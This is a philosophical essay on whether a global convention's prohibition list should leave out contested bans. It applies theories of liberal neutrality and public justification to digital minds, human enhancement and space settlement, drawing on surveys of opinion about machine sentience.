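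Nagel thinks people need protection from one another's convictions because they care so deeply about different things and cannot simply change what they care about. This reason does not depend on thinking that religion is unimportant or that all values are a matter of choice. He also warned that if governments could enforce whatever their members believed to be good, people with Sandel's ideals might create close communities and strong families, but people with other ideals would create theocracy, fascism or communism.

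Nagel thought the slavery example failed as an objection to liberal neutrality, because liberals want the state to be neutral only about questions it does not have to settle. Citizens can worship differently under the same laws, but they need a common decision on taxes or military spending. Slavery was part of the law of property, and the Constitution counted each slave as three-fifths of a person when allocating seats in Congress. Neither side regarded it as a matter of purely private morality.

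In a letter the magazine published that October, Sandel replied that this boundary depends on the moral question too, because abortion would not be a private choice if it were equivalent to killing an infant. Nagel answered that liberals need not pretend to be neutral about the fetus, and that he was not neutral himself. He wanted to know whether a devout Catholic could have a further, purely political reason to oppose a ban. He believed such a reason exists, but conceded that it is only one value among others. It might not persuade someone convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child, in which case the liberal argument "would have reached its limit with him".

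After the concession, Nagel and Sandel disagree less than their tone suggests. Nagel is right that a person can have a reason not to impose a true belief by force, but Sandel is right that this reason may not be strong enough, depending on how bad the permitted act is. The uncontested-only rule goes further than Nagel did, because it lets a single major objection defeat any ban, however terrible the act would be if the ban's supporters were right.

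The three disputed cases are not equally private under Nagel's boundary. An adult's decision to enhance their own body looks fairly private, though enhancing a child is less so. Digital minds are harder to treat as a private matter, since the law must decide whether someone can own one. Claims to other star systems need some public rule about who owns what. Nagel's argument therefore supports leaving out a ban on adult enhancement much better than it supports leaving out bans in the other two cases.

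### How far does the slavery analogy go?

The analogy with Sandel's cases is closest for digital minds. As with abortion, the possible victims have no vote, and people disagree about whether they are victims. Someone who is sure that programs cannot suffer will find it easy to leave the matter to the programs' owners, while someone who thinks programs can suffer will see that policy much as Lincoln saw popular sovereignty. The analogy is weaker for adults who choose enhancement, and weaker still for empty star systems, where the main dispute is over who gets the resources.

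Slavery differs from all of these cases because its victims could object. Enslaved people escaped, rebelled and described what their owners had done to them. Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved in Maryland, published his autobiography thirteen years before the debates. Anyone who doubted that slavery harmed people had to ignore this testimony. A digital mind's testimony would be harder to interpret, because its makers might have trained it to complain or to say that it was content. Lincoln could therefore be far more certain that slavery was wrong than today's opponents of digital minds can be of their own position, so it was more reasonable for him to insist.

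His proposal was also more modest than a worldwide ban. It would have stopped slavery from spreading to the territories but left it in place in the states that already had it.

The United States also differed from a global enforcer in having neighbors with different laws. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and enslaved Americans who escaped to Canada could live as free people. A global enforcer would have no such rivals, which is the danger Bostrom saw in any singleton. Nagel's worry about imposing disputed convictions is therefore more serious for a global enforcer than for a state.

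The lack of a rival is also a problem if a ban is mistakenly left *off* the list. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, whatever their purpose. If one country ran digital minds in conditions that its neighbors regarded as slavery, the neighbors could protest or refuse to trade, but the watchman would protect that country from any attempt to free the minds by force.

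## Why should the absence of a ban be the default?

Criminal courts presume that a defendant is innocent. Defenders of the uncontested-only rule can argue for a similar presumption about acts, under which the enforcer should leave an act alone unless the delegates agree that it is bad enough to stop by force.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) traces the idea from John Locke to the present. Locke held that people are naturally free to act as they think fit without asking anyone's permission, and John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on whoever argues for a restriction. In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that coercion "always needs some special justification", and Stanley Benn placed the burden on "the interferer", as the encyclopedia's *Public Justification* recounts.

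Suppose a woman starts to copy her own brain and the enforcer shuts off her computers. She can demand a reason, because the enforcer has stopped her from doing what she chose. If the enforcer leaves her alone, her neighbors may be appalled, but nobody has stopped them from doing anything.

The political economist Anthony de Jasay added a more practical argument. Nobody can disprove every possible objection to an act in advance, but an objector has to produce only one. If everything were forbidden until proved harmless, people would need permission even for everyday acts such as cooking.

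Delegates cannot establish a presumption of freedom just by writing a list of prohibitions. According to *Liberty, Presumption of*, rules written as prohibitions favor that presumption and rules written as permissions favor the reverse, but neither form logically establishes either presumption. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) doubts that any society treats liberty in general as its default. Some societies strongly protect particular liberties but often override even those. American authorities, for example, routinely confiscate property and leave its owners to prove that they owe no tax.

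Rawls accepted a presumption against legal restrictions, but his default for income and wealth was equal shares. He was writing about the institutions of a single society. If the delegates applied his default of equal shares to star systems, the first settlers to reach one would have to justify keeping it.

Even a sound presumption against bans settles only who bears the burden of proof. How strong the argument must be is a separate question, and it matters a great deal when people are unsure which moral view is correct. Feinberg thought that preventing serious harm to others could meet the burden, whether or not the person causing the harm agreed. The uncontested-only rule requires that person's agreement if their value system is a major one.

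### From a presumption to a veto

The theory of public justification comes closest to filling this gap. Its central principle is that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most versions imagine these members as better informed and better at reasoning than real people, so an objection that rests on a factual mistake does not count. Combined with the presumption of liberty, the principle gives each member a veto, because one sufficient objection defeats a law and leaves people free to do what it would have banned.

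The philosopher Gerald Gaus defended a version of this theory and examined which economic systems would pass its test. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), he concluded that socialism fails but a wide range of liberal views pass, from egalitarian ones to classical liberalism, which favors private property, markets and limited government. Within that range, he found that the test "tilts" toward the classical end.

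The tilt toward permissiveness arises because a law passes only if each member thinks its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and coercion is one of the drawbacks. People who mind coercion most will therefore reject the most laws, and everyone else has to do without those laws. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2011), Gaus observed that classical liberals tend to accept a narrower range of laws than other people do. Classical liberals are therefore in much the same position as the convention's most permissive delegate. Gaus was writing about property and taxes within a state, so applying his result to a global prohibition list extends his argument.

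Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, rejects the requirement that gives objectors this power. In Cato Unbound's *Final Words (for now) on Liberalism, Reason, and Authority* (2011), he argues that someone who resists a wrongdoer does not have to justify doing so by the wrongdoer's own values. If digital minds can suffer, a person who wants to stop their owner from tormenting them could likewise appeal to the minds' interests, even if the owner's values give those interests no weight.

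Gaus thought that respect for others as free and equal requires more than this. Gaus (2010) replied to Andrew Lister and another critic in *On two critics of justificatory liberalism*. He denied that the theory commits anyone to libertarianism, but accepted that many cherished values cannot justify as much authority over other people as their supporters would like.

### How Gaus's test allows some laws

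Because people seldom agree on the best law, a unanimity test might seem to leave them with no law at all. Gaus answered this worry with an example that Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, reproduces. Four people consider four possible laws on one subject, along with the option of having no law. They rank the options as follows:

| | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
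| Best | Law A | Law B | Law C | Law D |
| Second | Law B | Law A | Law A | Law A |
| Third | Law C | Law D | Law B | Law B |
| Fourth | No law | No law | Law D | No law |
| Worst | Law D | Law C | No law | Law C |

Law C fails because Betty and Doris would rather have no law than C, and law D fails because Alf would rather have no law than D. Everyone prefers laws A and B to no law, so these two are "eligible". Gaus would also discard a law if everyone agreed that another was better, but Betty prefers B to A while the others prefer A to B, so both remain.

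If the four had to agree on the *best* law, they would end up with none, since each has a different favorite. Yet all of them think they would be better off with either A or B than with no law. Gaus therefore requires them to agree only that a law is better than none, and then lets them choose among the eligible laws by some reasonable procedure. In a simple vote, A would beat B by three to one. Betty would lose, but she would still get a law that she prefers to no law.

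Charlie has the least power in this example because he prefers any of the four laws to none, so he cannot block any of them. Each of the others can block the one law they consider worse than no law. Under this test, people who badly want some rule have less influence than people who would be content without one.

The same test would make the convention's results somewhat stricter. In the earlier example, the three delegates wanted levels 2, 5 and 9 for digital minds, and considering each ban separately gave 9. Suppose each delegate instead compared every possible limit with having no limit (level 10), and preferred whichever was closer to the level they wanted. The delegate who wants 9 would prefer any limit above 8 to no limit, so the other two could outvote that delegate and choose a limit just above 8.

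On enhancement, the result would fall from 7 to just above 4, and on expansion into space from 8 to just above 6. These new results are almost exactly the medians. The size of the tilt therefore depends on how much the most permissive delegate would dislike having no rule. Delegate D, who wants no limits, would still block every limit.

### One ban at a time, or several together?

Comparing a law only with having no law may make it too easy to justify. Lister considers a case in which law A uses some coercion and law B uses more. One person, Alf, accepts A but sees no justification for the extra coercion in B. If all coercion needs a justification, he can ask why B should pass merely because it is better than no law.

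Gaus replies that this confuses showing that a law is better than nothing with showing that it is best. Betty might think that coercion brings real benefits only at the higher level, so A would be no use to her. Lister answers that Betty would then reject A, so A would fail too. If she thinks A is better than nothing, Alf can accept A and still demand a justification for the additional coercion.

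Lister thinks that anyone who applies the test directly to coercion should require a justification for each addition. He also points out that the smaller these additions are, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator. The uncontested-only rule makes small additions, since each further ban needs everyone's agreement. It therefore gives the most permissive delegate exactly what they wanted, while Gaus's comparison with no rule leaves some room for compromise.

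Larger packages have the opposite effect. Abortion opponents could propose a broad law against murder that also covers some abortions. Almost everyone would prefer this to no law against murder, so it would be eligible alongside a narrower law, and a majority could then choose the broad one. Similarly, public funding for high culture could pass if it were packaged with property rights. Lister objects that such packages let an unpopular policy pass by attaching it to a popular one.

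Gaus proposed treating issues separately only when all reasonable people consider them independent. By this test, culture and property are separate issues, since nobody would give up property rights just because the state had stopped funding opera. But someone might reasonably think that property rights are fair only if the poor get some protection, so property and welfare have to be considered together.

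Bans on the prohibition list could be connected in a similar way. Neyman's watchman would stop anyone from invading a country to free its digital minds. A delegate who regards those minds as slaves might accept a ban on invasion only if the list also banned enslaving them. Under Gaus's proposal, the delegates would then have to consider the two bans together.

The outcome would depend on how much everyone feared war. If delegates who wanted to own digital minds still preferred both bans to no list, the whole package could pass. If they preferred no list, neither the package nor the ban on invasion alone would have everyone's support. A contested ban might therefore get onto the list because its supporters can credibly refuse to agree to something else without it.

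### Testing reasons instead of laws

Lister thinks much of the tilt comes from applying public justification to laws, with inaction as the default. He prefers to apply it to the *reasons* for political decisions. If some reasonable people cannot accept a reason, everyone sets it aside, but they can still decide based on the reasons that remain. Disagreement about how to weigh those reasons does not stop the state from acting.

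At the convention, the delegates might exclude from debate both the claim that only God may create minds and the claim that humanity has a sacred duty to fill the universe with them. They could still discuss whether particular programs can suffer, how bad the suffering would be and how much the owners' freedom matters. A majority could then adopt or reject a ban, and one delegate's objection would not automatically decide the result either way.

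This change would not always help supporters of bans. A tradition that objects to enhancement only on religious grounds could no longer use that argument, and might lose the vote. Lister also acknowledges that the approach would allow some policies based on contested ideals of the good life, though many liberals turned to public justification to prevent such policies. The delegates would still have to decide which reasons every reasonable person could accept.

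The permissive default is also hard to defend by appealing to agreement. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, points out that reasonable people may also disagree about which default a unanimity test should have. If every basic principle needed unanimous support, the permissive default would be ruled out too.

The philosopher David Estlund, whose theory Lister was examining, answered worries of this kind by allowing only "qualified" points of view to veto a principle. A point of view was qualified only if it included acceptance of the correct standard of qualification. That avoids the contradiction, but someone still has to say which standard is correct, so a convention that took this approach could not claim that its default rested on agreement alone.

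### Does inaction coerce anyone?

The presumption against bans is most plausible if an enforcer that does nothing coerces nobody. *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (Boettcher, 2017) challenges the corresponding assumption about states. Some people believe that a state without employment regulations or limits on inheritance lets the economic system coerce workers. Others think such measures are needlessly coercive. If both objections count, every system of property has somebody who can veto it, and the test of public justification leaves a pressing question unanswered.

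*Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* gives an example that draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen. One person owns a town house and a country house, and a second person is homeless. If the state transfers the town house to the second person, it threatens the owner with punishment for keeping it and the second person with punishment for seizing the country house. If the state transfers nothing, it threatens the second person with punishment for seizing either house. Each policy involves two threats, so it is hard to say that only redistribution is coercive.

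The same is true of digital minds. Under a ban, the enforcer would threaten the owners, but without one, the police would threaten anyone who broke into a data center to free the minds, and the watchman would stop any foreign army that tried to do so. If the minds are persons, their owners may also be coercing them. A presumption against coercion cannot settle the dispute until someone decides whose coercion counts.

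The absence of a ban works much better as a default for adults who want to alter their own bodies. Letting them do so rarely requires the police to restrain anyone else, whereas a ban would require force against them or their doctors.

In *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, Shadd (2016) applies the unanimity test to an extreme case, an imagined follower of the nineteenth-century Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. This person values freedom and equality and wants to cooperate fairly with people of other outlooks, but considers every coercive state a threat to those ideals. Shadd argues that such an objector would be reasonable and could veto even a night-watchman state. A similar delegate at the convention might hate pandemic weapons and still vote against every entry, because each one would give a central enforcer more power.

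According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaus's main answer to such worries was that shared rules bring large benefits, so most people would accept an imperfect rule rather than have none. He also cautioned that having no law does not mean chaos, since social practices can coordinate people without one. Both points are plausible, but the second weakens the first, because people can more easily reject a law when they can manage well without it.

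Gaus did not think his theory led to a minimal state. In the Cato Unbound essay, he wrote that classical liberals must recognize many acceptable systems of property, and that most or perhaps all of them include transfer payments. He also called the rejection of a basic rule of justice "a grave conclusion" that people should not reach easily. Someone who rejects every contested ban to keep the list as short as possible therefore goes further than Gaus did.

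### Few shared reasons, many shared rules

In *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004), the philosopher Joshua Cohen supported minimal justification, which means presenting human rights without basing them on one particular religion or philosophy. He denied that this required minimal content, which means recognizing only a few rights, such as protection from violence. People may make a similar assumption about a prohibition list and think it must be short to be acceptable to many traditions.

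He argued that people can support the same right for different reasons, and that traditions can change. Confucians and Muslims, for example, might reinterpret their own texts and find support for rights that earlier followers rejected. Someone who counts only each tradition's present opinions will miss these possibilities.

A ban on cruelty to digital minds might win support in this way. A Buddhist could appeal to compassion, a utilitarian to the badness of suffering, and a Christian to people's duties toward whatever they create. They would not need to agree on why suffering matters, but they would have to agree that a program can suffer, and Cohen's distinction does not help with that. It also does not settle what the delegates should do if adherents of a major value system consider the arguments carefully and still reject the ban.

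### The *Lotus* principle

International law has a similar presumption in favor of states. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute him unless a rule prohibited it from doing so.

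The Permanent Court of International Justice, which preceded the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey in 1927 by its president's casting vote. The court reasoned that international law rests on the consent of independent states, so nobody should presume restrictions on them. Lawyers call the idea that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit the *Lotus* principle.

The court applied the opposite presumption abroad, holding that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Constantinople, but it could not have sent police to arrest him in Marseille.

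A global enforcer would operate on everyone's territory, so by this reasoning it needs authorization for whatever it does. That is a good argument for letting it enforce only the bans on its list, but it does not follow that everyone has a right to do whatever the list omits.

The International Court of Justice faced this distinction in 1996, after the United Nations General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorizes it. By eleven votes to three, they also found that no comprehensive and universal rule prohibits it.

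On a strict reading of *Lotus*, the lack of a prohibition would have settled the matter. Judge Gilbert Guillaume took roughly this view, arguing that states remain free to act where the law is silent. The court instead considered the laws of war and split seven to seven. With the president's casting vote, it concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it could not say whether that held in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. The president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, stressed that the court's failure to find a prohibition did not amount to permission.

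Judge Bruno Simma pressed this criticism further in 2010, when the court considered Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. The General Assembly had asked whether the declaration was in accordance with international law, and the majority answered that the declaration violated no rule. Simma agreed with that result but saw the reasoning as an outdated application of *Lotus*. He thought international law could be deliberately silent and could tolerate an act without approving of it.

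The delegates could adopt Simma's distinction by stating that the enforcer will not stop unlisted acts, but that nobody has a right to perform them. An owner of digital minds could not then claim the convention's approval, and later delegates could add a ban without taking away a right that the convention had granted. In the meantime, the owner could still treat the minds in any way that national law allowed.

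## What happens to digital minds if no ban is agreed?

Delegates who worry about digital minds could propose two bans, one on creating such minds and one on owners mistreating or deleting those that exist. Some major value system would very likely object to each, so the rule that only uncontested bans are listed would leave both off. Omitting the ban on creation favors people who want to fill the world with digital minds, while omitting the ban on mistreatment favors owners who believe their programs feel nothing.

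Leaving both bans off the list can produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose one delegate vetoes the ban on creating digital minds because she hopes for trillions of happy ones with full legal protection. A second delegate thinks no machine can have interests, so he vetoes any ban that protects digital minds, though he would gladly ban machines that imitate persons. The enforcer then allows trillions of digital minds to be created but doesn't protect them. The first delegate might never have accepted creation without protection, but she had no chance to say so because the convention considered each ban separately.

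Without a global ban, the legal status of digital minds depends on national law. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) points out in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that machines are by default property, which their owners can use and discard. A country could give digital minds rights, but an owner who disliked the law could easily move the software and run the same minds in another country.

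### Why can't objectors simply abstain?

Defenders of the permissive default can tell objectors that nobody will force them to create or own a digital mind. That is a good answer to people who would find ownership degrading, but not to people who fear for the minds, because a mind in someone else's data center suffers just as much whether or not the objector owns one. Leaving the choice to each person is fair only if the act does not gravely wrong someone else, as Sandel argues about abortion.

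Abstaining from creating digital minds may even make the average one worse off. People who abstain out of concern for digital minds would probably have treated them best, so the remaining creators will tend to be more careless. Their creations can't vote or lobby for better treatment. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, notes that no party or ethics committee systematically represents the interests that conscious machines might one day have.

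### Should anyone create a mind that might suffer?

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on all research that is intended to create artificial consciousness or is known to risk creating it. He fears a "suffering explosion". He thinks evolution already caused one on Earth by producing vast numbers of animals capable of pain, and that a second one among machines could be larger and more intense.

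Metzinger argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons, especially when the increase might be dramatic and irreversible. Nobody can calculate this risk, because science has no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. He considers it unethical to take an incalculable risk of that size. He would let new evidence shorten the moratorium or extend it past 2050. He also suspects that companies will have a reason to build machines that suffer, since a machine that feels bad when it fails might learn faster.

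Metzinger does suggest a possible way out. He lists four conditions that any suffering system must meet:

- It has conscious experiences.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience the suffering as its own.
- It can have negative states, which it would avoid if it could.
- It experiences those states as simply real, and cannot step back and see them as representations inside its own mind.

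If engineers could reliably block any one of these four conditions, the system could not suffer. The convention might then ban only machines that met all four, and delegates who hope for happy digital minds would have less reason to object. But nobody yet knows how to check a machine for consciousness, and Metzinger warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might itself produce the first cases of it.

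Metzinger's case for the moratorium also depends on the value judgment that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and many delegates would reject that judgment. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects to *Artificial Suffering* on different grounds, arguing that Metzinger's call rests on a category error and is unsound as he formulated it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch would rather regulate such research than stop it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and lay unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described holding her breath to try to escape the pain of having her mouth suctioned. Birch concludes that nobody should treat a being that might be sentient, meaning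 capable of experiences such as pain and pleasure, as though it felt nothing.

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. It is then reckless or negligent to put the system at risk of suffering without asking which precautions are proportionate. Birch would give that question to a democratic body such as a citizens' assembly, whose members would debate whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with their other commitments.

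For AI, Birch proposes that any company whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience should need a license and have to follow a code of good practice. He also wants regulation to "run ahead" of the technology, covering credible future risks as well as present ones. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog review of the book, Birch thinks a narrow moratorium might not prevent sentience from arising, while a broad one would mean giving up the benefits of AI.

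Birch expects reasonable people to disagree about what is proportionate, but he insists that society reach a decision "rather than leaving the matter unresolved indefinitely." The uncontested-only rule doesn't require a decision, so owners are free to do as they like for as long as people disagree.

In a 2026 reply, Lakhany argues that Birch's framework cannot both guide action and stay neutral about what consciousness is. Some people believe that all living things are conscious. If Birch gives their view full weight, plants and bacteria become sentience candidates and the framework can't guide action. If he admits only scientific evidence, he is no longer neutral. A convention that adopted Birch's test would have the same problem. Doing nothing would not make it neutral either, because each owner would then act on their own theory of consciousness.

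Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build machines of "debatable personhood" before scholars agree on a theory of consciousness. People could reasonably think that such a machine deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, or that it deserves far less. He doubts that any policy toward these machines would be safe.

Suppose a machine has a 15 percent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Schwitzgebel compares deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription with rolling a six-sided die and letting a bystander be killed if it lands on one. But treating all such machines as full persons would also have terrible consequences. In an emergency, a rescuer would have to save two machines and let one human die, though each machine is 85 percent likely to be an ordinary artifact. People could not freely switch off a dangerous system, and even testing it in a simulated world might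 count as deceiving it and invading its privacy.

In a later post, *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers some compromises. One is to count each machine as 15 percent of a person. The rescuer would then save seven machines over one human (7 × 0.15 = 1.05), but would save the human over six. Another is to grant "patchy" rights, such as full protection from assault and murder but no vote. He thinks this might be the best option if such machines exist, though it would make them second-class citizens if they really are persons. He mainly advises against creating them unless it is truly necessary.

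Banning the creation of digital minds, as that advice recommends, would avoid the dilemma. If the delegates can't agree on that ban, they will have to decide whether to ban mistreating digital minds when some already exist or are on the way. Under the permissive default, a deadlock on that question would leave those minds with no global protection.

### What would the bans cost?

Some people oppose a ban on creating digital minds for reasons other than cheap labor. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. They would not age or catch diseases. With enough hardware, they could think fast enough to live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

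Their pleasures might also be much stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made human pain more intense than human pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance. For people who think it important to create good lives, failing to create these minds would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of the future's potential value.

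How much a ban would sacrifice therefore depends on whether a happy life that never begins is a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." On that view, the ban deprives no digital mind of anything, because the minds it prevents never exist. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also, implausibly, give people no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. Some philosophers take the middle position that we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. They could support Metzinger's moratorium without thinking it sacrificed anything of great moral importance.

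Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. Suppose digital super-beneficiaries received 99.99 percent of all resources and humans kept 0.01 percent. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would have made the world so much richer. The compromise would also include measures against the mass production of misery, but if neither of the two bans is agreed, nothing on the prohibition list would secure those measures.

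A ban on deletion would carry its own risks. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) warns that indiscriminately giving AI systems a right to continued existence could eventually threaten humanity's survival. The ban would also be easy to abuse if creating minds stayed legal. Someone could make a billion minds, run out of money and leave everyone else to pay for the electricity. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that without any limit on deletion, there would be commercial pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, so enormous numbers of mature minds would have very short lives. Protection from deletion is much easier to defend if something else limits how many minds people create.

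### How copying changes the numbers

Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind quickly, and the copy is fully educated from the start. Shulman and Bostrom point out that population changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

To see how this might work, suppose that there are a million digital minds, that their number doubles every six months, and that the human population stays at eight billion. After *t* years there are 1 million × 2^(2*t*) digital minds. Suppose also that a fund of $80 trillion a year pays an equal basic income to everyone, human or digital. (All of these numbers are only illustrative.)

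| Years | Digital minds | Share of total population | Yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.01% | $10,000 |
| 5 | 1.0 billion | 11% | $8,900 |
| 6.5 | 8.2 billion | 51% | $4,900 |
| 7 | 16.4 billion | 67% | $3,300 |
| 8 | 65.5 billion | 89% | $1,100 |

For the first five years, the digital minds are a small minority. Eighteen months later they are a majority, and six months after that they make up just over two-thirds, which would be enough to amend many constitutions if they could vote. By the eighth year the basic income has fallen by almost 90 percent. A digital mind might still live well on that, but most humans could not. Paying according to need would not solve the problem, because the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

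This growth would stop when chips or energy ran short, but Shulman and Bostrom expect competition for scarce resources to push wages down toward the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. Governments could protect human incomes and political power by denying digital minds benefits and votes. If the minds are persons, those governments would be excluding most of their population.

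The example also shows how little abstention achieves. If half of the original creators had refused to take part, the population would have started at 500,000 minds and reached each level in the table only six months later. If 99 percent had refused, the delay would have been about three years and four months.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest possible restrictions on creating digital minds, such as requiring creators to post a bond to cover a new mind's needs, apply for a permit under a quota, or share their own vote with their copies. They think people would accept such rules for humans if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A country could adopt these rules on its own, but one that didn't could end up with far more digital minds and the wealth they produce. Global rules would be another contested ban, since some traditions would presumably see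 them as an attack on the freedom to have children.

Creators might also choose what their digital minds believe. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be right to design minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. The same methods could give any religion or party billions of loyal followers, so a value system too small to count as major could create enough members to qualify for the convention. Those new members would be unlikely to vote for a ban on creating minds like themselves. If delegates leave creation legal and plan to reconsider later, a very different electorate may make that decision.

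### Where opinion stands

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI policy experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create one by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

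The experts also estimated how fast the population would grow, assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median answers implied that within five years of that first mind, digital minds could have as much total capacity for well-being as a billion humans. If each had the capacity of one human, the population would have to double 30 times, or once every two months, which is three times as fast as in the example above. The experts disagreed about whether these lives would be good on balance, though they leaned slightly toward yes.

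Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, setting aside whether anyone could enforce it. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, and only 8 of 65 respondents rated it bad. Supporters wanted more time to prepare. Opponents worried that the moratorium would become permanent, or that computing power would build up during it and digital minds would then arrive suddenly and in huge numbers. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds important.

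Larger surveys have produced conflicting results on public opinion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Among the public, 31 percent agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience and 41 percent disagreed, as did 66 percent of the researchers. Asked whether developers should ever choose to build such systems, 41 percent of the public and 17 percent of the researchers said never.

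Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report much stronger support for a ban on developing sentient AI. In November and December 2024, 66 percent of a representative sample of 1,099 American adults favored one, up from 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. In a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, 57 percent did. According to the Sentience Institute, the median forecast for the 2021 result on the prediction site Metaculus was about 24 percent.

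Part of the gap between 31 and 66 percent may come from differences in the surveys' methods. Pauketat and colleagues excluded people with no opinion and counted everyone who agreed even somewhat. Dreksler and colleagues offered a five-point scale, and more than a quarter of the public neither agreed nor disagreed with a ban. The surveys also used different wording, so neither number reliably predicts how people would vote on an actual treaty.

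Support for protecting digital minds is weaker than support for not building them. Respondents to Dreksler and colleagues' survey were least willing to grant AI systems autonomy, civil and political rights, or rights to things like energy and updates, even when told to assume confidence that the systems had experiences. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would favor basic protection from harm and 30 percent would favor civil rights as well. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42 percent of AI practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI models will ever need protections like human rights, 17 percent rejected it weakly, and 21 percent were neutral. The delegate who would ban creation but refuse protection therefore holds a fairly common combination of views.

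On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Earlier that month, the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research and dark fiction, and that Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

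Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025 he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", as Dreksler and colleagues note. He has more recently argued that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

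A global ban on needless cruelty would demand much less than legal personhood, so the Pope's remarks do not clearly count against it. Suleyman's worry about control applies to what developers teach their models, and a ban on tormenting models would not require developers to teach them anything. The ban would still face opposition from delegates who see no victim to protect and do not want the enforcer inspecting their computers.

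## Can objectors opt out of enhancement and space expansion?

Abstaining seems a better answer for enhancement and space travel than for digital minds, since it does not protect minds that other people own. The Amish keep horses and buggies while their neighbors drive cars, and neither group needs to ban the other's vehicles. Perhaps people who dislike enhancement could likewise decline it, and people who dislike space settlement could stay on Earth.

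The reply that objectors can opt out works only if abstaining protects everyone they are worried about. Abstaining also has to be affordable, since people who would lose their livelihood by abstaining are hardly free to do so. And the people who go ahead must not permanently use up something to which the objectors have a claim. The Amish meet these conditions fairly well, although other people's cars make it less safe for them to travel by buggy.

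### Does enhancement wrong the child?

An adult can consent to taking a drug that improves memory, but an embryo cannot consent to genetic changes. For this reason, Bostrom, a prominent defender of enhancement, accepts in *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003) that leaving everything to individual choice is less appropriate in reproduction than elsewhere. He would outlaw genetic changes that are too risky, as well as those parents choose in order to damage a child or limit its opportunities. Most traditions would probably accept those bans.

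The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about genetic changes that most parents would consider improvements. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he observed that children can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, but cannot do this with a genome their parents chose. He feared that a woman whose parents had designed her might not see herself as the sole author of her life or as their equal.

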